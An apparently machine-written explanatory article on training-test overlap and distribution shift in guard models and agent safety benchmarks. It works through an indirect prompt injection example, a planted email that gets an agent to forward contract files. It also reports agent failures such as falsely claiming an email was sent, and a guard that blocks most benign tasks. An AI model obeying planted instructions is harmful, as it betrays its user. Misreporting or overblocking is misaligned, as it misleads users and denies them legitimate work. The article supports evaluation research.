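# Overlap and distribution shift between training data and evaluation benchmarks for AI agent safety

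## Training data, test benchmarks and the ways they can overlap

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client, a web browser or a payment service, and reading the results. An agent that can send messages and move money can also do damage, so developers often use a second model, called a guard model, to monitor it and label its behaviour safe or unsafe. The guard model learns from recorded agent runs labelled by people or other models, and researchers score it on a separate collection of labelled runs, called a benchmark.

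How well a score measures a guard's skill at spotting danger depends on how similar the test runs are to the training runs. A guard can do well on very similar runs just by recognising them, and it can do badly on very different ones for reasons that have little to do with that skill. Researchers call similarity between training and test examples overlap, or contamination when it makes a score unreliable. They call a systematic difference between the two distribution shift.

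### A planted instruction in the mail

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's unread mail. The agent lists the messages and opens them one by one. The third message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to forward every file in the Contracts folder to an outside address before answering. The agent obeys, the mail tool reports that four files were sent, and the user receives a summary.

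The full record of the run is its trajectory. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, write it as

τ = (u, T, (a₁, o₁), …, (a_L, o_L)),

where u is the user's request, T the descriptions of the available tools, and each a an action with the observation o that came back. The danger here entered through a message the agent read; the user asked for nothing wrong. The risk classification in *AgentDoG* (2026), a guard model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists this risk source as indirect prompt injection: malicious instructions sit inside external content such as a web page or document, and the agent carries them out unknowingly.

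A trajectory-level guard reads the finished record and gives one verdict on all of it. A step-level guard reads the request, the tools, the history so far and one proposed action, and gives its verdict before the action runs. In the mail run, the step-level guard would have to object to the forwarding call. Both guards have to look beyond the agent's last message, which is harmless, because a check on that message alone would pass the run. *AgentDoG* gives this reason for judging whole trajectories.

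Now put the run into a benchmark with the correct label, unsafe, and suppose the guard's training set contains one of these:

- The copy: the same trajectory, word for word.
- The paraphrase: a user wants a digest of unopened messages, and one of them tells the assistant to send all documents under Contracts to an external recipient before it replies.
- The template case: a user wants a summary of open tickets in a project tracker, and one ticket tells the assistant to upload the project's files to an outside server. The plot is the same and the tools are different.
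- The same-risk case: a travel agent (the software kind) reads a hotel's web page, where hidden text tells it to book the most expensive room. This is indirect prompt injection again, but the task, the tools and the harm have all changed.

Everyone counts a copy of a test item in the training data as overlap, and most recent definitions also count a paraphrase. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the remedy that fails against it. Its test for the most direct type is whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. A paraphrase meets this test because somebody needed the original to reword it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such an example a semantic duplicate. It has the same logical structure as the test item but different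 wording, so learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

Definitions of contamination differ on the template case, in which a new test item follows a familiar pattern. Angulo and colleagues class this as a separate type, distributional contamination. Keeping the test private does not prevent it, since no test item has to leak. Angulo and colleagues set no threshold for how much familiarity is too much, but they ask the evaluator to choose some harmless changes in advance (new names, new numbers, an irrelevant extra clause) and to report the score with and without them. In the mail run, the evaluator could rename the sender and the folder. If the guard's accuracy then dropped by much more than chance would explain, the guard had probably been relying on the template. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased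 Samples*, found the same problem in school mathematics, where a training question and a test question about people's ages followed one pattern with different numbers. They left it to the community to decide whether that is contamination.

This is particularly difficult for guard models. If a guard learns from the ticket example that an order found inside fetched content should not trigger an outbound transfer, and then handles the mail run correctly, it has learned more or less what its developers wanted. Yet the ticket example might still be a duplicate under the functional definition of Spiesberger and colleagues. Whether the resulting score is inflated depends on the claim it is used to support. It still supports a claim about "transfers ordered by planted text", but it may not support one about agent safety in general.

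Few researchers would exclude the same-risk case. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on texts that resembled the items of reasoning and coding tests without duplicating them, its scores did not improve. But some definitions of contamination are looser. *DCR* (2025), a method for quantifying contamination, defines four levels. At the semantic level, a training text d contaminates a benchmark text b whenever Sim(d, b) ≥ θ, where Sim is a similarity function and θ is a chosen threshold. Its example pairs a statement about who is president of the United States with one about who lost the election, which are different facts that imply each other. If θ is low enough, the hotel page could contaminate the mail run too. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) treats contamination as a matter of degree. Its detection method gives training data a score near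 100% and related but unseen data lower scores, some as high as 60%.

### From matching words to comparing meanings

Early checks on large language models looked for shared word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a long n-gram that appears in both a test item and a training document suggests copying. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, used 13-grams. The researchers tried to delete every 13-gram that the training text shared with a test set, along with a window of 200 characters around it. In a later analysis, they called a test example "dirty" if it had any such overlap with a training document and "clean" otherwise. This rule also flags harmless overlaps, such as a Wikipedia article in a test set that quotes one line of a book in the training data.

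*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes lexical matching as still standard practice. It takes every 50-character stretch of a test item that starts at the beginning of a word and computes the share that occurs somewhere in the training corpus. An item counts as clean below 20%, dirty at 80% or more, and suspicious in between. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), lexical matching found that 175 of 450 logic questions (38.9%) shared a 13-gram with the training pool, because the developers had drawn both from the same source and assumed that the source was used only for testing.

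Paraphrasing test items can hide them from overlap checks. Yang and colleagues had a strong language model reword the items of three well-known tests, and reword them again if an overlap check still caught them. They then trained small models on the reworded tests. A model with 13 billion parameters rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both scores were comparable to those of GPT-4, then among the strongest models. In a separate trial with 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs from each of three MMLU subjects, 10-gram matching found none of the reworded pairs.

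The models in this experiment trained on a reworded version of the whole test for 16 passes, which is extreme exposure, so the result does not show how much a few stray paraphrases would raise a score. It does show that a clean n-gram check is weak evidence that training data contains no test items. Yang and colleagues also found 21 reworded items from HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, in a training set that a language model had written and nobody had meant to contaminate. This finding is relevant to guard models because language models write much of their training data too.

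The usual alternative compares meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, an embedding, such that texts of similar meaning get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the mail run have the embedding (3, 4), and give the four training examples these invented values:

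| Training example | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the mail run |
|---|---|---|
| The copy | (3, 4) | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| The paraphrase | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| The template case | (24, 7) | 100/125 = 0.80 |
| The same-risk case | (5, 0) | 15/25 = 0.60 |

A test example's nearest-neighbour similarity is its similarity to the closest training example. If the training set holds everything in the table except the copy, the mail run's value is 0.96. The mean maximum similarity, or MMS, is the average of this value over all test examples. The MMS can be low even when a handful of test examples are exact copies of training examples, because a handful barely changes a mean over a thousand examples.

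Similarity checks still need a cut-off, and Yang and colleagues found no single one that worked even within MMLU. A threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 wrongly flagged many algebra questions. With an English embedding model, F1 on reworded algebra questions fell from 0.985 to 0.179 when the rewording was into Chinese. Their own method uses embeddings only to shortlist the closest training examples, and then has a strong language model judge each pair.

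### Three forms of distribution shift

Each trajectory x has a label y. The inputs, the share of unsafe cases and the rule that assigns the label can each change between the training data and the benchmark.

In a change of inputs, P(x) differs between training and test, but the right label for any given run stays the same. For example, a guard trained on short email tasks may be tested on forty-step coding sessions. Zheng and colleagues note a difference in length between two of their test sets: trajectories in R-Judge are relatively long, while those in TS-Bench-Dojo tend to be short.

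A change in the share of unsafe cases alters P(y) but not the distribution of runs within each class. Zheng and colleagues generated a pool of data that was 73% safe and 27% unsafe, then sampled an evenly split training set from it. Unsafe runs are rarer in real use than in either set. An imaginary guard that catches 90% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones would raise 550 alarms on 1,000 test runs split evenly, and 450 would be right. On 1,000 runs of which ten are unsafe, the same guard would raise 207 alarms, and nine would be right. The share of unsafe cases in the training data matters too, though apparently less. When Zheng and colleagues changed the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in one training stage from 25:75 to 75:25, their guard's F1 moved by about two points out of a hundred.

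A change in the labelling rule, where P(y | x) differs, is the easiest shift to overlook because the runs can look exactly alike. If the agent in the mail run reads the planted line, ignores it and writes its summary, the run is safe by outcome but unsafe under a rule that labels runs by whether an attack is present. Zheng and colleagues checked 100 runs by hand and labelled them by outcome. In 25 of these, an attack was present but led to no unsafe action, so a guard that had learned to flag every attack would get all 25 wrong.

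### Why a score needs both kept in check

Angulo and colleagues illustrate overlap with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. An examiner cannot tell from the mark which student reasoned. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for overlap either, because its effect varies by model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the developers removed the contaminated logic questions, and their models' scores changed by between 0.7 and 22.2 percentage points. Overlap can therefore change how models rank as well as raise their scores.

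When the shift is large, a low score is hard to interpret. The guard may lack skill, it may have learned a different rule for what is unsafe, or the test may consist of a kind of run that was absent from its training data. The choice of benchmark also matters when testing the agents themselves. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared four agent benchmarks and found that they ranked models differently. Of the 40 core benchmarks it classified, 24 measured only safety and not whether the agent still did its job.

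It is also hard to remove overlap without causing some distribution shift. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which followed GPT-3's matching procedure, repeats the warning that the clean part of a test may not come from the same distribution as the whole. For example, if evaluators remove every mail task that resembles a training example, the remaining mail tasks may be atypical.

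Researchers have argued for five practices in response. They are not rival schools, and one paper may follow several of them.

- Take training and test data from separate sources, check their similarity with embeddings, and trust the score if close neighbours are rare, as Zheng and colleagues do for their guard.
- Make the training pool broader than any single benchmark in its risk sources, run lengths and benign content, which Zheng and colleagues also recommend.
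- Treat a passed similarity check with suspicion, because Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of test items in training data that had already gone through standard filters.
- Hold out whole benchmarks, since *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that classifiers of malicious prompts look considerably better when the training data include other examples from the test's own dataset.
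- Match the training data to the setting of use, so that a guard which must stop single actions before they run learns from single actions, and one which audits finished runs learns from whole trajectories.

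## How agent safety benchmarks differ in risk sources, length and benign content

All five practices depend on what the benchmark contains. A training set can be close to one benchmark and far from another, because two "agent safety" benchmarks may share no attacks, tools or definition of "unsafe".

Some benchmarks are collections of labelled recordings, so researchers can score a guard on them directly. These include the older R-Judge and ASSEBench, and the newer ATBench (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and HINTBench (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

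Others are test environments, which give an agent tasks and tools, often with traps, and use a program or a judge to check what it did. AgentDojo, AgentHarm, Agent Security Bench and OpenAgentSafety are of this type. To score a guard with one of these, researchers must either put the guard between the agent and its tools, or record some runs and label them. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *ToolSafe*, running language models on tasks from AgentDojo, AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench and labelling the individual tool calls. The test part of the resulting benchmark, TS-Bench, consists of AgentDojo-Traj, AgentHarm-Traj and ASB-Traj.

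The figures below for ATBench, TS-Bench and HINTBench come from their developers. The sizes of the other six benchmarks come from *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a May 2026 survey. Li and colleagues measured the lengths of R-Judge and ASSEBench.

| Benchmark | Size | Risk sources | Average length | What gets a verdict | Safe / unsafe | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
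| R-Judge | 569 records | harmful requests, injection, risky use of harmless tools | 5.25 turns, 470 tokens | whole run | mixed | agent records, described as real |
| ASSEBench | 2,293 records | the same, in 15 risk types | 4.96 turns (safety part), 5.75 turns (security part) | whole run | mixed, with a strict and a lenient standard | agent records |
| ATBench | 1,000 runs | eight, from harmful requests to the agent's own errors | 9.01 turns, 3,950 tokens | whole run | 503 / 497 | synthetic |
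| TS-Bench (test part) | 7,188 tool calls | harmful requests, injection, harmful tools, risky use of harmless tools | one call plus the history before it | single step | 3,774 / 1,633, plus 1,781 "controversial" | agents acting in three test environments |
| HINTBench | 596 runs | the agent's own failures | 24.0 steps | whole run and single steps | 166 / 430 | 536 synthetic, 60 reconstructed from real cases |
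| AgentDojo | 97 tasks, 629 attack cases | injection | depends on the agent | whether the attack succeeded | depends on the agent | live, in a test environment |
| AgentHarm | 110 tasks, 440 with variants | harmful requests | 2 to 8 tools per task | whether the agent completed the harmful task | depends on the agent | live, with synthetic tools |
| Agent Security Bench | 10 scenarios, 16 attack types | injection, poisoned memory, backdoors | depends on the agent | whether the attack succeeded | depends on the agent | live, in a test environment |
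| OpenAgentSafety | 356 tasks | unsafe tool use and data leaks, even under benign requests | depends on the agent | whether the agent caused harm | depends on the agent | live, with real tools in isolated containers |

The last column should be read with caution. Li and colleagues call R-Judge's records real, in contrast to their own synthetic ones, but at least one seems to contain a placeholder tweet from a simulated tool. In that record, which Zheng and colleagues reproduce, the agent reads a tweet with the ID "789GHI" from an account called BevBuzz and then tries to block Amazon and PayPal on a network. A real agent may still have produced those actions. HINTBench's 60 "real-world" runs are also not original logs. Wang and colleagues rebuilt them from patterns in audits of office agents, rewrote the sensitive details and released no raw logs.

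### Where the danger comes from

In AgentDojo, an honest user asks for an ordinary task in email, banking, travel or office work, and the attack is in the data that the tools return.

In AgentHarm, by contrast, the user openly asks the agent to carry out a harmful task from one of 11 categories, which include fraud, cybercrime and disinformation, and the benchmark tests whether the agent complies.

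HINTBench has no attacker at all. Wang and colleagues admit only runs in which the user's instructions are benign, the tools are valid and the feedback is not hostile. They sort what goes wrong by the constraint that the agent broke:

- Goal: the user asks for a comparison of hotels and the agent books one.
- Capability: the agent tries to edit a document that it only has permission to read.
- Factual: a tool returns a price of $120 and the agent reports $90.
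- Procedural: the agent submits a transfer without confirming the recipient and the amount.
- State: the email tool reports a failure and the agent tells the user that the message went out.

HINTBench covers only failures with high-stakes or irreversible consequences in their context, such as a wrong payment or a leak of private data. This restriction also applies to labelling, so a guard trained to flag every mistake would wrongly flag ordinary bugs.

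The guard needs different evidence in each benchmark. In AgentHarm, the user's request often reveals the danger. In AgentDojo, the request is always benign, so the guard has to detect that an action serves somebody other than the user. In HINTBench, it has to check the agent's output against its tool results. In one example, an address lookup for a hotel times out, but the agent still reports a street address and says the hotel is directly on the beach. The wording isn't suspicious, so a guard can only catch the error by checking the answer against the failed lookup.

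A guard can therefore be good at one of these and poor at another. When Mou and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to moderate chat content, it caught 81% of the unsafe steps in AgentHarm-Traj but only 22% of those in AgentDojo-Traj. Both percentages count only unsafe steps, so the different shares of unsafe cases in the two sets cannot explain the gap. The most likely explanation is the difference in risk source, though the tools and tasks also differ.

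The user's request can also mislead a guard. In an ATBench case that Zheng and colleagues discuss, a user asks the agent to publish a trading signal for Tesla shares but orders it to post instead that the company is under investigation for fraud. The agent ignores the order and posts the verified signal. ATBench labels the run safe because its labels depend on what the agent did. Here too, the labelling rule can differ from the one used in training, so a guard trained to flag every malicious request would get the run wrong.

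ATBench mixes eight risk sources, grouped under user input, observations from the environment, external tools and the agent's internal failures. An average score can hide large differences between them. When Li and colleagues asked models to name the source of the risk in unsafe runs, GPT-5.4 was right 73.8% of the time if the source was a malicious user. If it was a malicious tool, three of the four models they compared, including GPT-5.4, scored near zero. Naming the source is harder than detecting the danger, so the difference would be smaller for a guard that only has to label a run unsafe. The results still suggest that two benchmarks with the same risk sources could differ in difficulty just because the proportions differ.

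Risk sources also differ in vocabulary. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 1,139 synthetic runs for *PASTABench* in which danger emerges gradually from changes in the environment, such as a warning that the files to be deleted are critical. When they replaced the explicit hazard words with neutral ones, open-weight models largely lost the ability to intervene in time, while the leading closed models did not. A guard that does well on one risk source may have learned to recognize its words, which may not appear in another benchmark.

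### Turns, tokens and what counts as long

Papers describe R-Judge's length differently because they compare it with different benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues call it long relative to TS-Bench-Dojo, their name for AgentDojo-Traj. Li and colleagues treat it as short compared with ATBench, where runs average 9.01 turns against R-Judge's 5.25. Wang and colleagues report averages of 5.43 turns for R-Judge, 8.97 for ATBench and 24.0 for their own HINTBench.

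The items in TS-Bench-Dojo are short partly because each step-level test ends at the action under review, so the guard usually receives only part of a run. In a trial by Zheng and colleagues, an agent made about 4.2 tool calls per AgentDojo task. If a four-call run yields one item per call, the items contain one, two, three and four actions, or 2.5 on average. Items from one run also share a request and most of their history, so a margin of error that treats the 1,220 items in AgentDojo-Traj as independent is too narrow.

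Runs with similar numbers of turns can differ greatly in their number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). ATBench first came out with 500 runs and later with 1,000. Between the two releases, the average number of turns went from 8.97 to 9.01, while the average number of tokens went from 1,520 to 3,950. Compared with R-Judge, the current ATBench is 1.7 times as long in turns and 8.4 times as long in tokens. If a guard were trained on runs of nine short turns, its training data would match the current ATBench in turns but have far fewer tokens per run.

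*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a guard that compresses a long run into a short internal summary and consults it while reading the full record. The guard beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.9 to 13.2 points of accuracy on ASSEBench but by only 0.8 to 2.9 points on R-Judge. A simple explanation is that fine-tuning alone had already reached 89 to 92% on R-Judge, which left less room for improvement. *TRACE* instead attributes the smaller gain to R-Judge's shorter context. But by Li and colleagues' figures, the two parts of ASSEBench together average 5.24 turns, almost the same as R-Judge, and ASSEBench is only about a quarter longer in tokens. That difference seems too small to explain the gap, although *TRACE* used its own split of ASSEBench, which may have had longer runs.

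The distance between the first sign of danger and the harm probably matters more than the length of the run. Padding a run with harmless turns makes it longer without making it much harder to understand. In some ATBench runs, Li and colleagues planted a risk early that takes effect only several turns later, so the guard has to connect two distant events.

HINTBench tests a related skill, identifying the risky steps in a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling risky runs from safe ones, but only 36 when it also had to point to the risky steps and name the exact kind of failure. Wang and colleagues accept an answer within three steps of the right one, a seven-step window that covers less than a third of an average HINTBench run. The same window would cover an entire R-Judge record of typical length, so the task would test almost nothing there beyond naming the failure.

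### Safe runs and legitimate use of sensitive tools

Most benchmarks of recorded runs contain safe examples, but these vary widely in how hard they are to recognize as safe. The easiest are runs in which nothing could have gone wrong, such as looking up the weather. Runs in which the agent uses a powerful tool that it is entitled to use are much harder.

If the user asks the mail agent to send the four files in the Contracts folder to her lawyer, the correct forwarding call is the same as the one the planted message ordered, except for the address. A guard that has learned to flag every forwarding call would block both the attack and the legitimate email to the lawyer. It would still get a perfect score on a benchmark whose safe runs are all summaries and lookups.

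Legitimate use of sensitive tools appears to be rare in existing benchmarks but not missing, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as largely absent. They reviewed all 575 errors that their guard made on five test sets totalling 3,962 items. Of the 307 false alarms, 134 (43.6%) were benign uses of sensitive tools, so such cases make up at least 3% or so of all items. The true share must be higher, because this count excludes the cases that the guard classified correctly. Another 79 false alarms were runs with suspicious content that the agent had handled safely. Together, the two groups account for more than two thirds of the false alarms. Safe cases that look dangerous are apparently much harder for guards to classify than the rest, so a benchmark with few of them will make an over-defensive guard look better than it is.

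Some benchmarks include safe runs that resemble unsafe ones. For ATBench, Li and colleagues generated safe and unsafe variants of the same scenario. In the safe variant, the risk is absent, or the agent resists or handles it correctly. Wang and colleagues made risky runs by altering safe ones at one to three points. In both cases, the guard can learn little from the tools alone. But neither method guarantees many cases like the lawyer's copy, because a safe variant in which the agent refuses an attack contains no powerful action for the guard to approve.

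A benchmark can also leave out borderline cases that a guard will meet in real use. Three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidate runs for HINTBench, and Wang and colleagues kept only the runs that all three accepted. They dropped the 331 candidates (29%) on which the annotators disagreed, which makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the borderline runs. TS-Bench labels such cases "controversial", meaning potentially unsafe. Mou and colleagues gave this label to 315 of the 731 steps (43%) in AgentHarm-Traj.

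Some test sets contain no safe runs. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the part of the AgentHazard benchmark used to test its guard contains only unsafe runs and so cannot reveal false alarms. The guard had its largest lead over its rivals on this part, but that lead is little evidence of how often the guard would interrupt legitimate work.

A benchmark with no benign runs can still measure false alarms if its labels are detailed enough. Every run in PASTABench leads to a hazard, but Sun and colleagues marked the turn at which the first sign of danger appears and the turn after which the harm becomes irreversible. Stopping the agent before the first sign is effectively a false alarm. The 16 models they tested did this in 47% of runs on average, and they almost never stopped the agent too late. Scoring each run only as a whole would have counted these premature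 stops as successes.

### How the share of unsafe cases changes a score

Researchers usually report a guard's performance as an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe cases that the guard catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, and in terms of counts it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of unsafe cases caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of unsafe cases missed. If a share p of the test is unsafe, and the guard catches a share r of the unsafe cases and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, this becomes

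F1 = 2rp / (rp + p + f(1 − p)).

The score therefore depends on p, which is a property of the test, not the guard. The imaginary guard described earlier catches 90% of unsafe cases and passes 80% of safe ones (r = 0.9, f = 0.2). On an evenly split test of 1,000 cases, its F1 is 900/1,050, or about 0.86. In AgentDojo-Traj, 352 of the 1,220 steps are unsafe. With the same rates, the guard would catch about 317 of them, miss 35 and raise 174 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.75.

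The table repeats the calculation for other shares, and adds a useless guard that flags everything.

| Test set | Unsafe share | F1 of the 90/80 guard | F1 of a guard that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined real use | 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| AgentDojo-Traj | 29% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| ATBench | 50% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| HINTBench | 72% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Any all-unsafe set | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

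The score in the first row is low because only about 4% of the guard's flags are correct at that share of unsafe examples. On a set with only unsafe examples, the guard that flags everything scores higher than the one that can partly tell safe examples from unsafe ones.

Published F1 scores can look decent even when they are close to what a guard would earn by flagging everything. If controversial steps count as unsafe, 72% of the steps in AgentHarm-Traj are unsafe, and flagging every step earns an F1 of 83.6 out of 100. In tests by Mou and colleagues under that rule, GPT-4o scored 84.8 and ShieldAgent-THU, a specialised guard, scored 82.6.

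Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, has the opposite problem: it can be misleadingly high when most cases are safe. Zheng and colleagues report 71.1% accuracy and an F1 of zero on AgentDojo-Traj for Qwen3Guard, another chat moderation model. Safe cases make up 71.1% of that set, so the guard in effect labelled every case safe.

The simplest remedy is to report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Neither rate changes with the share of unsafe cases, as long as the cases within each class stay the same. Readers can then calculate precision for the share of unsafe cases in their own setting, which they cannot do from an F1 score alone.

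### One name, several test sets

A benchmark's name does not pin down the test. The survey gives R-Judge 569 records, while Li and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both use 564. Five records can hardly change a result, but other differences are larger:

- ASSEBench has 2,293 records, of which 1,476 concern safety and 817 security. Zheng and colleagues tested their guard on 762 from the security part. Hong and colleagues used the lenient labels and their own split.
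- ATBench can mean the release with 500 runs or the one with 1,000. The ATBench length that Wang and colleagues quote matches the earlier release.
- HINTBench has 596 runs, but its main results cover only the 536 synthetic ones, which raises the unsafe share from 72% to 75%.
- AgentHarm is a set of 110 tasks, or 440 with variants. AgentHarm-Traj is 731 labelled tool calls from agents at work on AgentHarm tasks. Zheng and colleagues drop the 315 controversial ones and test on the remaining 416, under the name TS-Bench-Harm.

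The last case shows how much such a choice can affect a guard's score. Suppose the 90/80 guard is as accurate on controversial steps as on the other steps in whichever class the evaluator assigns them to. Its F1 on AgentHarm-Traj is then 0.91 if the evaluator counts controversial steps as unsafe, 0.86 if the evaluator drops them, and 0.75 if the evaluator counts them as safe. No real guard would be this consistent, since controversial steps are the ones it is most likely to classify inconsistently. But the 0.16 range here comes entirely from the evaluator's decision, and it is larger than many of the differences between guards that papers report as progress.

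Published scores on ATBench differ even more. Li and colleagues report an F1 of 76.7 for GPT-5.4, and Zheng and colleagues report 69.8. Both used 1,000 runs but gave the model different instructions, which may explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues report 96.8 for the same model on a benchmark of the same name.

A higher share of unsafe runs could raise F1 for every model, but it cannot explain this gap by itself. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, caught 15.3% of the unsafe runs in the test by Li and colleagues and had an F1 of 25.5. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, its F1 was 75.8. Even with no false alarms, a guard must catch at least 61% of unsafe runs to get that score, so the runs, the instructions or both must have differed substantially between the two tests. Comparing ATBench scores across the two papers therefore cannot show which guard is better.

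Overlap checks inherit the same problem. A clean check against one release of ATBench does not cover the runs that appear only in another.

### Forty benchmarks on six axes

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* classifies 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 that test agents' behaviour, using six axes. It sets apart R-Judge, ASSEBench and three other works because they test or train judges, or propose defences, instead of testing agents in action.

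| Axis | Question | Distribution over the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Where does the danger come from? | environment 13, other agents 9, task structure or incentives 8, the agent's own tendencies 6, user 4 |
| Fidelity | How realistic is the setting? | sandbox 34, containers with real tools 4, live systems 1, tools imitated by a language model 1 |
| Capabilities | What can the agent do? | fixed set of tools 26, open-ended tools 7, planning with memory 6, text only 1 |
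| Scoring | Who decides what is unsafe? | fixed rules 28, a language model 7, a mixture 4, human-written rubrics 1 |
| Granularity | What does the verdict cover? | an action 16, a pattern over many scenarios 11, an outcome 10, a disposition 3 |
| Safety and usefulness | Does it also measure whether the agent does its job? | safety only 24, separate scores 12, joint score 3, refusals of legitimate requests 1 |

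Only six of the 40 benchmarks test dangers that come from the agent's own tendencies, and those six cover behaviours such as resisting shutdown rather than the everyday mistakes in HINTBench. Few benchmarks use realistic settings. According to the survey, those with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers, found unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86% of the vulnerable tasks even when the prompts were benign. If this pattern holds, a guard trained on sandboxed runs would encounter more unsafe cases in a realistic setting, and probably different ones.

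An agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the 24 safety-only benchmarks, the same weakness as in a test without safe runs. A guard that blocks too many benign tasks can also score well on them. On AgentHarm, Zheng and colleagues found that ShieldAgent-THU cut the agent's score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 1.3, the lowest of any guard they tried, but also reduced the share of benign tasks completed from 70.9% to 18.7%. The survey classifies AgentHarm as safety-only, although it evidently has benign tasks that other researchers use, so the count of 24 may be slightly too high.

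The classification is open to question in other ways. The survey describes scoring by a language model as the dominant approach, but its own count lists 28 benchmarks scored by fixed rules and seven by language models. One author assigned the risk categories, and three language models then checked them for errors. The models suggested no change in 99.1% of cases, a figure that the survey says probably overstates the reliability of the assignments. A few mistakes would not remove the large imbalances, such as 34 sandboxes out of 40.

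The survey's researchers found that benchmarks rank models differently by running 12 models on four of them: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent (another test of indirect prompt injection) and ODCV-Bench, which puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets by breaking rules. They measured agreement with Kendall's W. For m rankings of n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model ends up with the same total. The result was W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, so rankings drawn at random would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

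This W is below the average for random rankings, which is 1/m for m rankings, or 0.25 for four. The average correlation between pairs of rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is −0.2 if each benchmark supplied one ranking. This means that models that ranked high on one benchmark tended to rank slightly low on another. A correlation this weak could easily arise by chance, so it is not evidence that safety on one benchmark comes at the expense of safety on another.

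The benchmarks may still have something in common, because the test could easily have missed real but weak agreement. With 12 models and four rankings, agreement is significant under the usual chi-square test only when W reaches about 0.45, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.26. The result might also have been different with another dozen models, particularly if they had varied more in safety.

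A single W also doesn't show which benchmarks disagree. AgentDojo and InjecAgent share four of the six axes, while AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench share none. If the axes explain the disagreement, as the survey claims, the first pair should agree much more than the second. Testing this would require a separate correlation for each pair, and with only 12 models those correlations would be imprecise. The four benchmarks also cover only three of the survey's ten risk categories.

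The test covered only agents, and agreement could be better or worse for guards. Still, given this result, anyone who takes a good score on one benchmark as evidence of general agent safety needs to justify that inference. The same applies to a good score from a guard whose training data resembles that benchmark more than the others.

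## The view that separate sources and a similarity check are enough

Several developers defend a guard's score by taking the training and test data from different datasets, then searching the training data for near-copies of the test items. If they find almost none, they conclude that the guard was not trained on the test items and that its score reflects skill.

Collecting the training and evaluation sets separately removes the most likely routes for overlap, such as shared requests, templates and tools. The similarity search then catches accidental overlap, such as when two datasets borrowed from the same place. If the search uses embeddings, it can also find paraphrases that word matching would miss. This approach takes little compute because it requires no retraining, and the test keeps its distribution because the evaluator deletes no items.

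An audit of AgentDojo-Traj gives some idea of how much a shared source can raise a score. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests a rule based only on which tool is called. The rule gives each tool the label, safe or unsafe, that most of its calls had in the training portion, and gives unfamiliar tools the overall majority label. With all four AgentDojo domains in both portions, but no run in both, the rule reached an F1 of 0.90. With one domain held out, its F1 fell to 0.50, not far above the 0.45 that a guard gets there by flagging everything. Only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also occurs in another domain, so the rule gave most held-out steps the overall majority label. A guard trained on other datasets can't have memorised these tool labels unless those datasets happen to contain the same tools with the same labels.

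### How the check works

Mou and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure:

1. Choose the text that will stand for each example. Both teams tried the user's instruction alone, the tool descriptions alone, and the two together.
2. Turn every text into an embedding. Both teams used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open embedding model with eight billion parameters.
3. Compare each test item with every training item and keep the highest cosine similarity.
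4. Summarise these highest values over the whole test set.

In symbols, let t₁, …, tₙ be the embeddings of the test items and s₁, …, s_m those of the training items. The nearest-neighbour similarity of test item i is

qᵢ = maxⱼ cos(tᵢ, sⱼ),

and the summaries are all statistics of the list q₁, …, qₙ:

- The maximum is the largest qᵢ, which belongs to the test item with the closest match.
- The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of the qᵢ do not exceed.
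- The mean maximum similarity is MMS = (q₁ + … + qₙ) / n.
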